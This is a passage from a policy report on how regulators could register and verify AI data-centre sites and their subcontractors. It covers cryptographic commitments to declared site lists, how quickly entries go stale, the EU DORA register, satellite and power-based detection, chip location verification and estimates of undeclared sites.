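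If only the regulator can see the register, it has to do all the checking itself, and people who send it tips cannot tell whether it already knows about a site. The register can also leak. Data Center Dynamics' *WikiLeaks publishes list of AWS data center locations, colo providers* notes that AWS had mostly kept the leaked addresses secret until then, or hidden them behind other company names. A regulator's register would hold many companies' addresses in one place, so a single leak could expose them all.

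The best arrangement is probably for companies to publish exact addresses for large campuses that they or their suppliers have already announced. For rooms in shared buildings, they would publish only how many there are in each region. The register would hold the remaining addresses, along with tenants, uses and backup arrangements. This would withhold the details that seem most useful to an attacker and still let outsiders check the biggest sites.

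### A fingerprint of a secret list

A company that does not trust even a regulator with its full list can still commit itself to the list's contents by publishing a hash of it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, for example of 256 bits. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string. In practice, nobody can work out an unpredictable text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash.

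Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) applied this to arms control in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. They were trying to break a deadlock in which the United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, and North Korea did not want to hand over what amounted to a list of targets. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had suggested in 2005 that cryptography could help with such declarations.

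Their scheme uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left. Suppose a company has four sites and writes an entry for each, $s_1$ to $s_4$, with the site's address, operator and date. $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means that one text follows another.

1. The company picks a secret random number $r_i$ for each site and computes $h_i = H(r_i \| s_i)$.
2. It combines the four hashes in pairs: $a = H(h_1 \| h_2)$ and $b = H(h_3 \| h_4)$.
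3. It combines those two into the top hash, $R = H(a \| b)$, and publishes only $R$.
4. Months later an inspector asks for the fourth entry. The company hands over $s_4$, $r_4$, $h_3$ and $a$.
5. The inspector computes $h_4$ from $s_4$ and $r_4$, then $b$ from $h_3$ and $h_4$, then the top hash from $a$ and $b$. If the result equals the published $R$, the entry was in the original list in exactly this form.

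The inspector learns nothing about the other three sites. Even with a list of 40 sites, checking one entry takes only six additional hashes. Addresses are easy to guess, so without the random numbers, anyone could hash the entries they suspected and look for a match.

To prove when the company computed the hash, Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, which the other side supplies. The company must have computed the hash between receiving that number and publishing the result. An entry can also contain the hash of further details. A data centre's entry might give the address at first, with the company waiting until just before a visit to reveal the number of chips.

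A match proves that the company has not altered the entry since it published the fingerprint. It does not prove that the entry is true or that the list is complete. A company can hash a false address as easily as a real one. If it uses 44 sites and lists only 40, it still gets a valid fingerprint, and all 40 entries match.

The fingerprint helps once somebody finds one of the missing four, because the company can't add the site afterwards and claim it was always there. But in the simple tree, the company would have to open every entry to settle whether the site was on the list. Philippe and colleagues solve this by giving every square on a map its own place in the tree, including the empty ones. For North Korea they used 151,200 squares, each a little over a mile by a little under one, for an expected 100 to 200 sites. The inspector names a square, and the country opens only that entry, which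 contains either a site or a commitment that there is none. If the entry lists no site, a special inspection follows.

A worldwide grid of the same kind would have about 233 million squares, and an ordinary computer could still hash all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the escrow among its cryptographic tools. The company would have to agree in advance that refusing to open an entry, or losing the entry's random number, counts as a failed check. It would also have to replace a hash function that showed signs of weakness. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A company that could do this with its list could show different versions to different inspectors.

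Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives a country a reason to declare everything from the start. The strength of that reason depends on the chance that somebody finds an undeclared site, and the fingerprint does not raise that chance.

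## How can a list be kept up to date?

A fingerprint commits a company to what it declared on one day, but the sites it declared keep changing. If a building changes owner or a cloud company moves its chips, an entry that was true in January can be false by June. How quickly a list goes out of date depends on what its entries contain and how soon someone corrects them.

### Events that make an entry false

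Many of these events can't be seen from outside. SpaceX's purchase of xAI, announced in February 2026, changed who controlled xAI's data centres, and Anthropic's agreement in May to use all of Colossus 1 gave that site a new user. Other changes are physical. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon's sites in Bahrain had the same addresses and owner but no longer supplied computing to customers.

| Event | What becomes false | Who knows first |
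|---|---|---|
| New lease | The list of tenants, or the list of sites if the building is new to it | Landlord and new tenant |
| Sale of the building | Owner | Seller and buyer |
| Change of operator | Operator | Owner of the building, old and new operator |
| Chips moved | Capacity, perhaps the country | Owner of the chips |
| New customer on the same chips | User | Compute provider or reseller |
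| New subcontractor | Chain of companies | The company that hired it |
| Expansion, damage or closure | Capacity and dates | Operator |

An AI developer is rarely the first to know about a change among the companies behind its computing. If Lancium sold its land in Abilene, OpenAI's computing would carry on as before, and OpenAI might not hear of the sale for months. A flow-down clause could oblige each company to pass such news up the chain, but the delays would add up. If Lancium, Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI each had 30 days to pass on the news or, in OpenAI's case, correct its list, the correction could take 120 days. Reporting directly from Lancium to a register would cut this to 30 days, but whoever ran the register would first have to know that Lancium was part of the chain.

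### How fast a list goes stale

Suppose that each entry changes $r$ times a year on average, that changes are independent of each other, and that any change makes the entry false until the next refresh. The chance that an entry is still true after $t$ years is then $e^{-rt}$. If the company refreshes the whole list every $T$ years, the share of stale entries climbs from zero just after a refresh to $1 - e^{-rT}$ just before the next one. The average over the whole interval is

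$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}.$$

With $r = 0.3$, a yearly refresh leaves about 14% of entries stale on average, a quarterly one about 4% and a monthly one about 1%. On a list of 40 sites, a yearly refresh would leave five or six entries stale on a typical day, and a monthly one would usually leave none.

The rate of 0.3 is illustrative, not measured. It also depends on what an entry contains, because each extra field can also change. If operators change at a rate of 0.1 a year and users at 0.2, an entry with both fields goes out of date at a rate of 0.3 a year. An entry with only an address would stay accurate much longer. Changes are not always independent, since a takeover can make every entry for a company false on the same day.

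The formula covers only errors in existing entries, not sites that were never listed. Sites that open between two refreshes are also missing until the next one. If the number of sites grows steadily at a rate $g$, the average share missing because of this growth follows the same formula, with $g$ in place of $r$. OpenAI's sub-processor list gives a rough idea of the size of this gap. Its entry for Microsoft went from 16 countries at the end of April 2025 to 23 in July 2026, a growth rate of about 0.3 a year. If OpenAI had refreshed that entry only once a year, the entry would have lacked about 14% of the countries on average. This is only one supplier, and the number of sites may grow faster or slower than the number of countries.

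### Fixed dates or single events

A fixed date makes it easy to see who is late. Every company has to file by the same day, and one that files nothing stands out. The weakness is the time between the date the data describe and the date anyone can use them. If that delay is $d$ years, the average stale share becomes

$$1 - e^{-rd}\,\frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}.$$

Reporting each event avoids the long wait between refreshes. If companies always take the full period $d$ allowed for reporting a change, the stale share is $1 - e^{-rd}$. The table compares the arrangements, again with $r = 0.3$.

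| Arrangement | Average share of stale entries |
|---|---|
| Yearly refresh, available at once | 14% |
| Yearly refresh, available four months later | 22% |
| Monthly refresh, available at once | 1% |
| Monthly refresh, available one month later | 4% |
| Every change reported within 30 days | 2% |
| Every change passed through four companies with 30 days each | 9% |

The last two rows apply only if companies report every change. When a company sends no report, others can't tell whether nothing changed or the company forgot to report a change. Suppose companies never report one change in ten, and the next report on a site corrects its whole entry. In the long run, a tenth of all entries will be false, because that is the chance that the latest change to a site went unreported. A full confirmation once a year, if it catches everything, cuts this to about 1.4%. The two methods therefore work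 best together, with companies reporting each change and confirming every entry once a year.

Advance notice gives a customer time to object to a new sub-processor, and an inspector might want to see a building before the servers arrive. But plans can change. Oracle and OpenAI had planned to take the Abilene expansion that went to Microsoft, so an entry based on their plans would have been wrong. Some changes also leave no time for notice, as when customers had to move their work out of Bahrain. A register could list advance notices as "planned" and count them as facts only after the company confirms that the change has happened.

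### A register of subcontractors in practice

Financial firms in the European Union already have to keep a record of their technology suppliers that includes several levels of subcontractors. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, aims to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their information and communication technology (ICT) fails. Each firm must maintain and update a "register of information" on all its contracts for ICT services, according to the *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) from the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs). These are the European Banking Authority (EBA) and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets. In Germany alone, about 3,600 institutions had to file, according to KPMG's *Neue Meldeanforderungen im Third-Party-Risk-Management* (2025). The register is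 probably the largest test so far of whether companies can report their subcontractors.

The register is a set of linked tables. Implementing Regulation 2024/2956, published on EUR-Lex, fixes the columns and lets each firm add as many rows as it needs. One table covers the contracts, including the countries where the provider stores and manages data. Another lists each provider's name, identification code, headquarters country and ultimate parent company. A third gives every company in the subcontracting chain a rank, with 1 for a provider that contracts directly with the bank, 2 for its subcontractor, and so on. Each row in this table also identifies the company that receives the subcontracted service, so a supervisor can rebuild the chain.

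Suppose a bank buys fraud-detection software from a firm that runs it on Oracle's cloud, in a building that Oracle rents. In the register, the software firm has rank 1, Oracle rank 2 and the colocation operator rank 3. The register goes further down the supply chain than any AI developer's list. However, the ESAs require data on subcontractors only where the service supports a critical or important function, so the entry for an office chat tool can stop at rank 1. The register also gives locations only by country, so an inspector could not use it to find the building.

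DORA requires firms to keep their register current, submit it once a year, and tell their supervisor in good time about planned contracts for critical or important functions. A question submitted to the EBA quotes a further duty to report the number of new ICT agreements at least once a year. The submitter asks whether the yearly register already fulfils this duty.

The supervisors ran a voluntary trial in 2024. According to workshop slides from the EBA (2024), they froze the data on September 6, then cleaned it and checked its quality until October 31. The ESAs' December summary of the results covered nearly 1,000 registers. Only 6.5% passed all 116 checks, but half of the rest failed fewer than five, so most were close to acceptable.

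The rules were still changing during the first compulsory collection, in 2025. Registers had to show the position on March 31 and reach the ESAs by April 30, according to RegAlert's *ESAs Decision on reporting of information for CTPP designation (corrigendum consolidated)* (2025). Vixio's *EU Clarifies DORA Register Of Information Reporting Requirements* (2025) reports that the EBA published answers about several key fields on March 28. According to the CSSF's *DORA* (2025), the ESAs then changed some of their validation rules, and the CSSF, Luxembourg's supervisor, kept its portal open for corrected registers until May 31.

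The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, collected its members' complaints in *DORA Register of Information* (2025). National supervisors had used different file formats and interpreted the validation rules differently. Some rejected a file at the first error without reading the rest, and many common errors were as minor as a capital letter in the wrong place. Supervisors also differed on the date that the data should describe, so two banks could give different information about the same provider and both be correct. AFME's account is one-sided because it wants less work for its members, but the problem with dates matters for any list that several companies fill in.

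AFME also asked for three months between the reference date and the deadline. That would give firms time to check their data, but every entry would be three months old when it was filed. The 2026 collection already had about that much delay. Firms filed registers showing their position on December 31, 2025 by the end of March, and made corrections until the end of April. At the illustrative rate of 0.3, nearly 10% of entries would have been stale by then, and about a third by the time the next year's corrected registers replaced them.

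### What the checks catch

EBA's *Explanation of data quality feedback from Registers of information (RoI) validations* (2025) lists four groups of 2025 checks: technical checks on the file, checks against the data model, business rules, and checks of company identifiers. The main identifier is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that companies anywhere in the world can obtain. European companies can instead use the EUID, the code from their national business register.

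Identifiers cause trouble because a bank has to enter an LEI for its supplier, but AFME points out that suppliers in general have no duty to get one, and those outside the EU have no EUID to use instead. Some firms seem to have entered placeholders. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* gives two examples of what new checks in 2026 would reject: "9999999DUMMY99999999", which has the right number of characters, as the code of a provider's parent company, and "not applicable" as the name of a provider.

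The supervisors therefore tightened their checks in 2026. In February, CSSF's *DORA* (2026) told firms that the existing rules would now apply to more fields, so a register that had passed in 2025 might fail. By March 16, about two weeks before the deadline, only 40% of the firms required to file with the CSSF had done so. In April the ESAs ran a further round of checks on the registers' content. A register marked "Accepted" on Malta's portal could still fail that round, according to MFSA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on Digital Operational Resilience for the Financial Sector* (2026), a circular from the Maltese supervisor.

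*DORA additional data quality feedback* (2026), from the Swedish supervisor Finansinspektionen, describes 23 new checks for the April round. The supervisor says the previous collection revealed several flaws in data quality. The new checks cover two tables, one of providers and one of reporting firms, but not the table with the chain of subcontractors. They consist of three checks on names, seven on providers' main identification codes, six on additional codes, five on parent companies, one on the headquarters country and one on the reporting firm's total assets. The asset check compares the figure with the firm's other reports where possible.

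None of these checks would detect a supplier that a bank had left out, and neither would the general measures in the EBA's annual report (2026). For reporting through its data platform, the EBA measures completeness as the share of expected templates that never arrived, which was 0.03% in 2025, and accuracy as the share of automatic rules that the files failed, which was 0.04%. A bank that omitted its largest subcontractor from an otherwise correct file would not affect either figure. BaFin, the German supervisor, expects correct and complete information, according to a letter from the fund industry association BVI, but that expectation is not itself a check for missing suppliers.

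The registers were still good enough for their main purpose. On November 18, 2025, the ESAs designated 19 critical ICT providers, which they now oversee directly. They started from the data in the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 include Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses and two colocation operators, Equinix and Digital Realty's Interxion. The AI developers' lists don't include colocation operators.

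However, even a flawed register can identify the biggest providers. Thousands of firms use Microsoft, so the result is the same if 50 of them forget to list it. A data centre that serves one AI developer might appear on only one list, so a single omission would remove it from the register. A register of compute sites would therefore need more accurate entries than DORA does, or several companies in each chain would have to report the same site independently.

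### One site under several names

Independent reports are useful only if somebody can tell when they describe the same place, and buildings don't usually have a code that would show this. DORA's codes identify companies, and Projective Group, a consultancy, still counts inconsistent codes among the frequent errors in the registers.

Open Supply Hub, a non-profit database of factories and other production sites, has to solve this every day. It began in 2019 as the Open Apparel Registry, for the clothing industry. Brands, campaign groups and factories contribute lists, often of the same factories, and the database gives each site a permanent public identifier, the OS ID. A new entry goes through these steps:

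1. A contributor submits the site's name, address and country.
2. The software converts the address into coordinates and compares the name and address with existing records.
3. If an existing record is very similar, the software adds the entry to it, under the same OS ID.
4. If the similarity is borderline, a person decides.
5. If nothing is similar, the site gets a new record and a new OS ID.

The matching software handles spelling variants well, as it does "Co., Ltd." in place of "Company Limited". It can still list one factory twice, or merge two factories that share an industrial estate and part of a name. Making the software stricter reduces false merges but produces more duplicates. Staff can merge or split records afterwards. Other errors come from the source, which may give an office address instead of the factory's, or an address the factory has since left.

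The owner or manager of a site can also claim its profile. Once Open Supply Hub confirms that they represent the site, they can add to the record and correct it. They know about changes early, but they also have reasons to leave things out, so their updates aren't necessarily accurate.

Abilene would be hard for such software. The state's filings for Buildings 1 and 3 have different project names, addresses and owners, and Epoch AI lists a third address. If the software compared names and addresses, it would probably list the campus as several sites. Grouping buildings by distance alone would put these buildings together, but might also merge OpenAI's campus with Microsoft's next door. It would help to give each building and each campus its own identifier, and to record which campus each building belongs to. A shared building needs one identifier, with a separate line for each tenant.

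### The minimum record for a compute site

The events and errors above suggest which fields a record needs. The table gives them for Building 1 at Abilene, as far as public sources allow.

| Field | Building 1 at Abilene | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent site identifier | A new code that no other site will ever get | Names, addresses and owners change |
| Coordinates | A point inside the building | The campus has at least three addresses |
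| Legal entity at each layer | Land: Lancium. Building: Abilene DC 1, LLC. Operation: Crusoe. Chips: Oracle. Use: OpenAI | One layer can change while the others stay the same |
| Capacity | About 100 megawatts | Reveals expansions and large movements of chips |
| Start and end dates | Oracle's first racks from June 2025, no end date | Separates past, present and planned use |
| Source | State filing for the building's owner, Crusoe's announcement for the chips | Lets someone else check the entry |
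| Date last confirmed | The last day on which someone checked | Separates an unchanged entry from a neglected one |

Four of the five names in the third row are company or group names. A real record would need the exact legal entity and its number in a company register, as Google Cloud gives for its subcontractors. An LEI would be better where one exists, but a company that only holds a building, like Abilene DC 1, LLC, may not have one.

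Each layer needs its own sources and dates. A filing that names the building's owner doesn't show who owns the chips, and the owner's dates stay the same when a new user moves in. When a layer changes, the company should add an end date to the old line and start a new line. If it overwrote the old line, an auditor could no longer find out who ran the site the year before.

The date of last confirmation is the easiest field to provide, but it is the weakest part of today's lists. OpenAI puts a single date on its whole list, which shows when OpenAI last edited the page but not when anyone last checked the entry for Malaysia. If the register also stored the date each change was reported, the regulator could compare it with the date of the change and see how late each company reports. After a year or two, the regulator could replace the illustrative 0.3 with a measured rate for each field, and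 ask for frequent confirmation only of the fields that change often.

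## How can sites and subcontractors missing from a list be found?

A company can date and confirm every entry on its list and still omit a site. But a large data centre leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. Satellites photograph the building, a utility supplies its power, a manufacturer knows how many chips it sold, and the people who built the site know it exists. All of these sources have gaps that a company could exploit to hide a site.

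### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres from above by their combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which examines one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee.

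Epoch's researchers found some Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio. In Mississippi, they knew from news reports only that Amazon had data centres in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there, and confirmed that these were Amazon's by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

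In both cases they already knew roughly where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Commercial images are also expensive. Prices start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering Malaysia's roughly 330,000 square kilometres once would cost at least about $5 million. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to spot cleared land and new buildings. A searcher could use them to choose which places to examine in sharper images.

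Permits can supply the address that an image search lacks. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre in the United States normally needs an air quality permit. The application often names the facility's owner and gives the number of planned buildings, and it sometimes includes blueprints. Reading every application in a state might reveal sites that no company had announced. However, local governments differ in what they put online, and the listed owner may be a holding company, as at Abilene.

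Images are better for checking a company's claims about a known site than for finding an unknown one. On April 21, 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and part of the building still had no steel in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The evidence is clearer for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Someone had sent up an aeroplane to take those photographs, so people already suspected a problem at the site.

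Some data centres are hard to recognise from outside. According to Epoch AI, the standard Amazon building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. A few rooms of AI servers in a shared city building aren't visible from outside at all. Analysts can also misread equipment they can see. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch now expects an estimate of the power supply for a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

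Epoch's coverage has grown quickly. When its database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In early December it covered 99 sites with an estimated 46% (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%).

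Most of the other half is probably not secret, because Epoch adds the largest sites first and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. But nobody knows how many sites are missing. The 99 sites Epoch lists have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. If the remaining capacity has the same computing power per watt and is divided into sites of 50 megawatts each, there are about 370 more sites at Epoch's central estimate, and between about 80 and 730 across its uncertainty interval. That range is wide enough that a company could hide several sites without the estimate revealing them.

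### Estimating chips from electricity use

Utilities know their large customers, so their records are a promising place to look for unlisted data centres. Grid operators also publish some plans. Epoch AI uses announcements by MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, because many of the large new connections they list are data centres.

A record of power use does not reveal what the power is for. Converting it into a number of chips takes several assumptions. Consider a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips:

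1. The chips sit in servers of eight, which makes 1,250 servers.
2. Each server draws about 10.2 kilowatts at full load, or 12.75 megawatts for all of them, roughly 13.
3. Cooling and other building equipment add 30%, a ratio of 1.3, which brings the total to about 17 megawatts.

This is the maximum, but data centres use on average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. The building ratio varies from about 1.2 to 1.5. Storage and networking outside the servers would add more, but are not counted here.

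An inspector has to work backwards, from the meter to the chips. Suppose that the meter shows an average of 12 megawatts. If $k$ is the power per chip at full load including its share of the server, $c$ the building ratio and $u$ the average load, the number of chips is

$$N = \frac{12{,}000 \text{ kW}}{k \, c \, u}.$$

For the H100, $k$ is about 1.28 kilowatts. For Nvidia's newer B200, it is about 1.75 kilowatts, since a server with eight B200s draws around 14 kilowatts.

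| Chip | Building ratio | Average load | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.3 | 70% | 10,300 |
| H100 | 1.2 | 60% | 13,100 |
| H100 | 1.5 | 80% | 7,800 |
| B200 | 1.5 | 80% | 5,700 |

The same reading is therefore consistent with anything from 5,700 to 13,100 chips. A site with both types could be anywhere in between.

Malaysia plans to compare chip imports with electricity use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says it is virtually impossible to count chips accurately from power use alone without knowing the server configurations and the building ratio, and that imported chips can go uninstalled for a long time. It concludes that reliable checks would need physical inventories or a way to track individual processors. The trade minister had not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers.

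The method can still catch large discrepancies. Under the assumptions above, a site running 10,000 H100s would draw at least 9 megawatts on average, so a reading of 2 megawatts would need an explanation. But if 2,000 of the 10,000 chips were elsewhere, the remaining 8,000 would draw about 9.3 megawatts at a typical load, and the reading would not reveal that any were missing.

Power records can also miss a site, or most of its consumption. One meter may cover many tenants in a shared building. A data centre with its own gas turbines draws less from the grid, or nothing. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was supplying Colossus with 150 megawatts, but that figure did not include power from the on-site turbines.

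### Sales and customs records

Chips are easier to count when they are new, because few companies design and make the most advanced ones. Those companies' sales give a total that doesn't depend on any list of data centres. Epoch uses a total like this to estimate its coverage. If a company bought 100,000 chips and its listed sites hold 80,000, the other 20,000 are unaccounted for.

Chips are harder to trace after the first sale. A customs record shows where a shipment went, but the buyer may resell the chips, lease them or move them to another building. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed requiring exporters and owners to notify the US government of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. CNAS (2025) says this would allow much better tracking of chips abroad. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification”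 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the number of chips that evade US export controls at tens of thousands a year.

The companies that house the servers could fill part of this gap. In an advisory on Mondaq, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns data centre operators that they can be liable under US export rules for chips that tenants or sub-tenants bring in, even if the operator is not American and only rents out space. The firm advises them to find out which chips are in the building, who owns them, who has access and what they are for. An operator that did so would have the information that colocation operators in Malaysia are said to lack. Operators have a strong reason to ask, since civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is more.

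### Timing a signal from the chip

Location verification tests where a chip is after the sale. It relies on a server at a known place, called a landmark:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signal's speed is $v$ and the round trip takes $t$, the distance to the chip is

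$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

A round trip of 1 millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Detours in the cable, busy network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen $t$, so the chip is usually closer than the bound. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow answer could come from a chip nearby or far away.

This makes the method harder to fool than satellite navigation, though much less precise, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A smuggler can feed a chip a false GPS signal but cannot make the reply arrive faster than light would allow. The method has worked on real H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

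On an ordinary network the bound can be very loose. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes an exercise in which someone in British Columbia measured round trips to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Those to Amazon's were several times faster. A verifier would need landmarks close to the chips, with fast connections between the two.

Locating a chip to within 100 kilometres is often enough for export controls. A circle of that radius around a landmark in Singapore excludes China but includes Johor Bahru in Malaysia, where Epoch lists large data centres, so timing alone could not show whether a chip was in Singapore or Malaysia. It also could not identify the building, so OpenAI's campus at Abilene would be indistinguishable from Microsoft's.

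A chip may fail to respond because it is switched off in a warehouse, has broken down or is running in a country where its owner has blocked the test. The test can therefore help to find missing sites only if the verifier has a register of all the chips that should respond. If a company owns 10,000 chips and 9,000 of them respond from near its declared sites, it has to account for the other 1,000. But the 9,000 could include chips in an undeclared building a few kilometres from a declared one.

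The secret key is the weak point, because someone who extracted it from a chip could put it in another device near the landmark and make the chip appear to be there. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. It is not yet known whether it would work as well with hundreds of thousands of chips, or against someone trying to imitate a fingerprint.

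Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of verifying a chip's location and concluded that signal timing and physical inspections are the best two. In a companion cost-benefit analysis from 2026, Miller and Feldgoise found timing more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections, according to the summary in CSET's *export controls*. Combining the two makes sense because timing tests cover thousands of chips that nobody has time to visit, and inspectors can examine servers that don't respond to the tests.

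An inspector can also check a site by video, directing someone there who holds the camera, which costs less than a visit. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says a video inspection is easier to fake than an in-person one and warns that AI could generate a false feed. Because in-person inspections are expensive, it suggests reserving them for high-risk exports.

### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

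In December 2025 Nvidia presented optional software that customers can install to monitor their chips, including where they are. An honest operator could use it to support its list, but anyone with chips to hide would not install it.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a House version with sponsors from both parties followed six days later. Cotton's office conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof". That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

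Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful. Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had responded to the measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster co-sponsored the bill, so his account is not neutral, but the demonstrations on H100s also suggest that the measures are feasible.

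By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. The Senate had already added it to its version of the annual defence bill, while the White House had commented on the chip measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that his was the last approval needed to include the bill in the final defence package, and that the bill had changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the whole package, as it has every year for half a century.

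Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it may not lead to signal timing. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and lets the department choose whether the mechanism is software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced.

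The requirement also applies only to chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country, so it would not help find a missing site in the United States.

### Company filings and reports from staff

The methods described so far are of little use for finding a missing subcontractor, because a company that cleans, guards or repairs a data centre doesn't show up in an image or a chip count. It does have contracts, and evidence of these may appear in either party's documents. Cape Fear Advisors, for instance, found four of Anthropic's business relationships only in the other party's papers. Suppliers also tend to publicise their work. Epoch AI learned how many chips Crusoe planned for Abilene from Crusoe's impact report, and found details of another Crusoe site in a tax agreement.

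A regulator could do this systematically by asking suppliers to name their customers and developers to name their suppliers. If Crusoe named Oracle as a tenant and Oracle's list had no entry for Crusoe, the omission would be obvious. The comparison fails when both parties leave the contract out, and many small private firms publish no accounts in which it would appear.

Staff can report relationships that appear in no public document. Electricians know which company pays them, and a technician who replaces broken servers usually knows more about a site than any outsider. But their knowledge is incomplete, especially where a tenant uses a false name, as Amazon did in Manassas. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how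 many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

A small calculation shows how much the number matters. If each of $n$ people who know about a hidden site has a chance $p$ of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.5%, an illustrative figure, the chance of a report within a year is 63% with 200 people and about 10% with 20. A company could lower the chance further by choosing people it trusts or by lying to them about what the building is for. In a country that punishes informants, everyone may keep quiet for the same reason, and then the formula greatly overestimates the chance.

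### Estimating what two lists both miss

Comparing two lists from different sources gives an estimate of how many sites are on neither. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some, release them, and check what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose that a company declares 60 sites and outsiders, working independently, find 50. When an auditor compares the lists, 40 sites are on both. The outsiders have found 40 of the 60 declared sites, or two thirds. If they are equally good at finding undeclared ones, their 50 sites are two thirds of everything, and the total is 75. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ sites on the two lists and $m$ on both,

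$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75.$$

The two lists together contain 70 different sites, 60 plus the 10 that only the outsiders found. That leaves about 5 on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone means the total could easily be anywhere from 70 to 81.

Deliberate hiding makes the estimate too low. A company that leaves a site off its list on purpose will probably also try to hide it from outsiders, for instance by putting a holding company's name on the permits or using a few rooms in a shared building. Outsiders will then find a smaller share of undeclared sites than of declared ones, so the 10 undeclared sites they found mean that more than 15 exist. The table shows how the total changes.

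| Share of undeclared sites that outsiders find | Undeclared sites | All sites | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, as for declared sites | 15 | 75 | 5 |
| Half | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| One third | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| One tenth | 100 | 160 | 90 |

The numbers 60, 50 and 40 are the same in every row, so the auditor could not tell from the two lists which row is right. The estimate of 75 is useful as a rough minimum, and 5 missing sites would be reason enough to keep looking.

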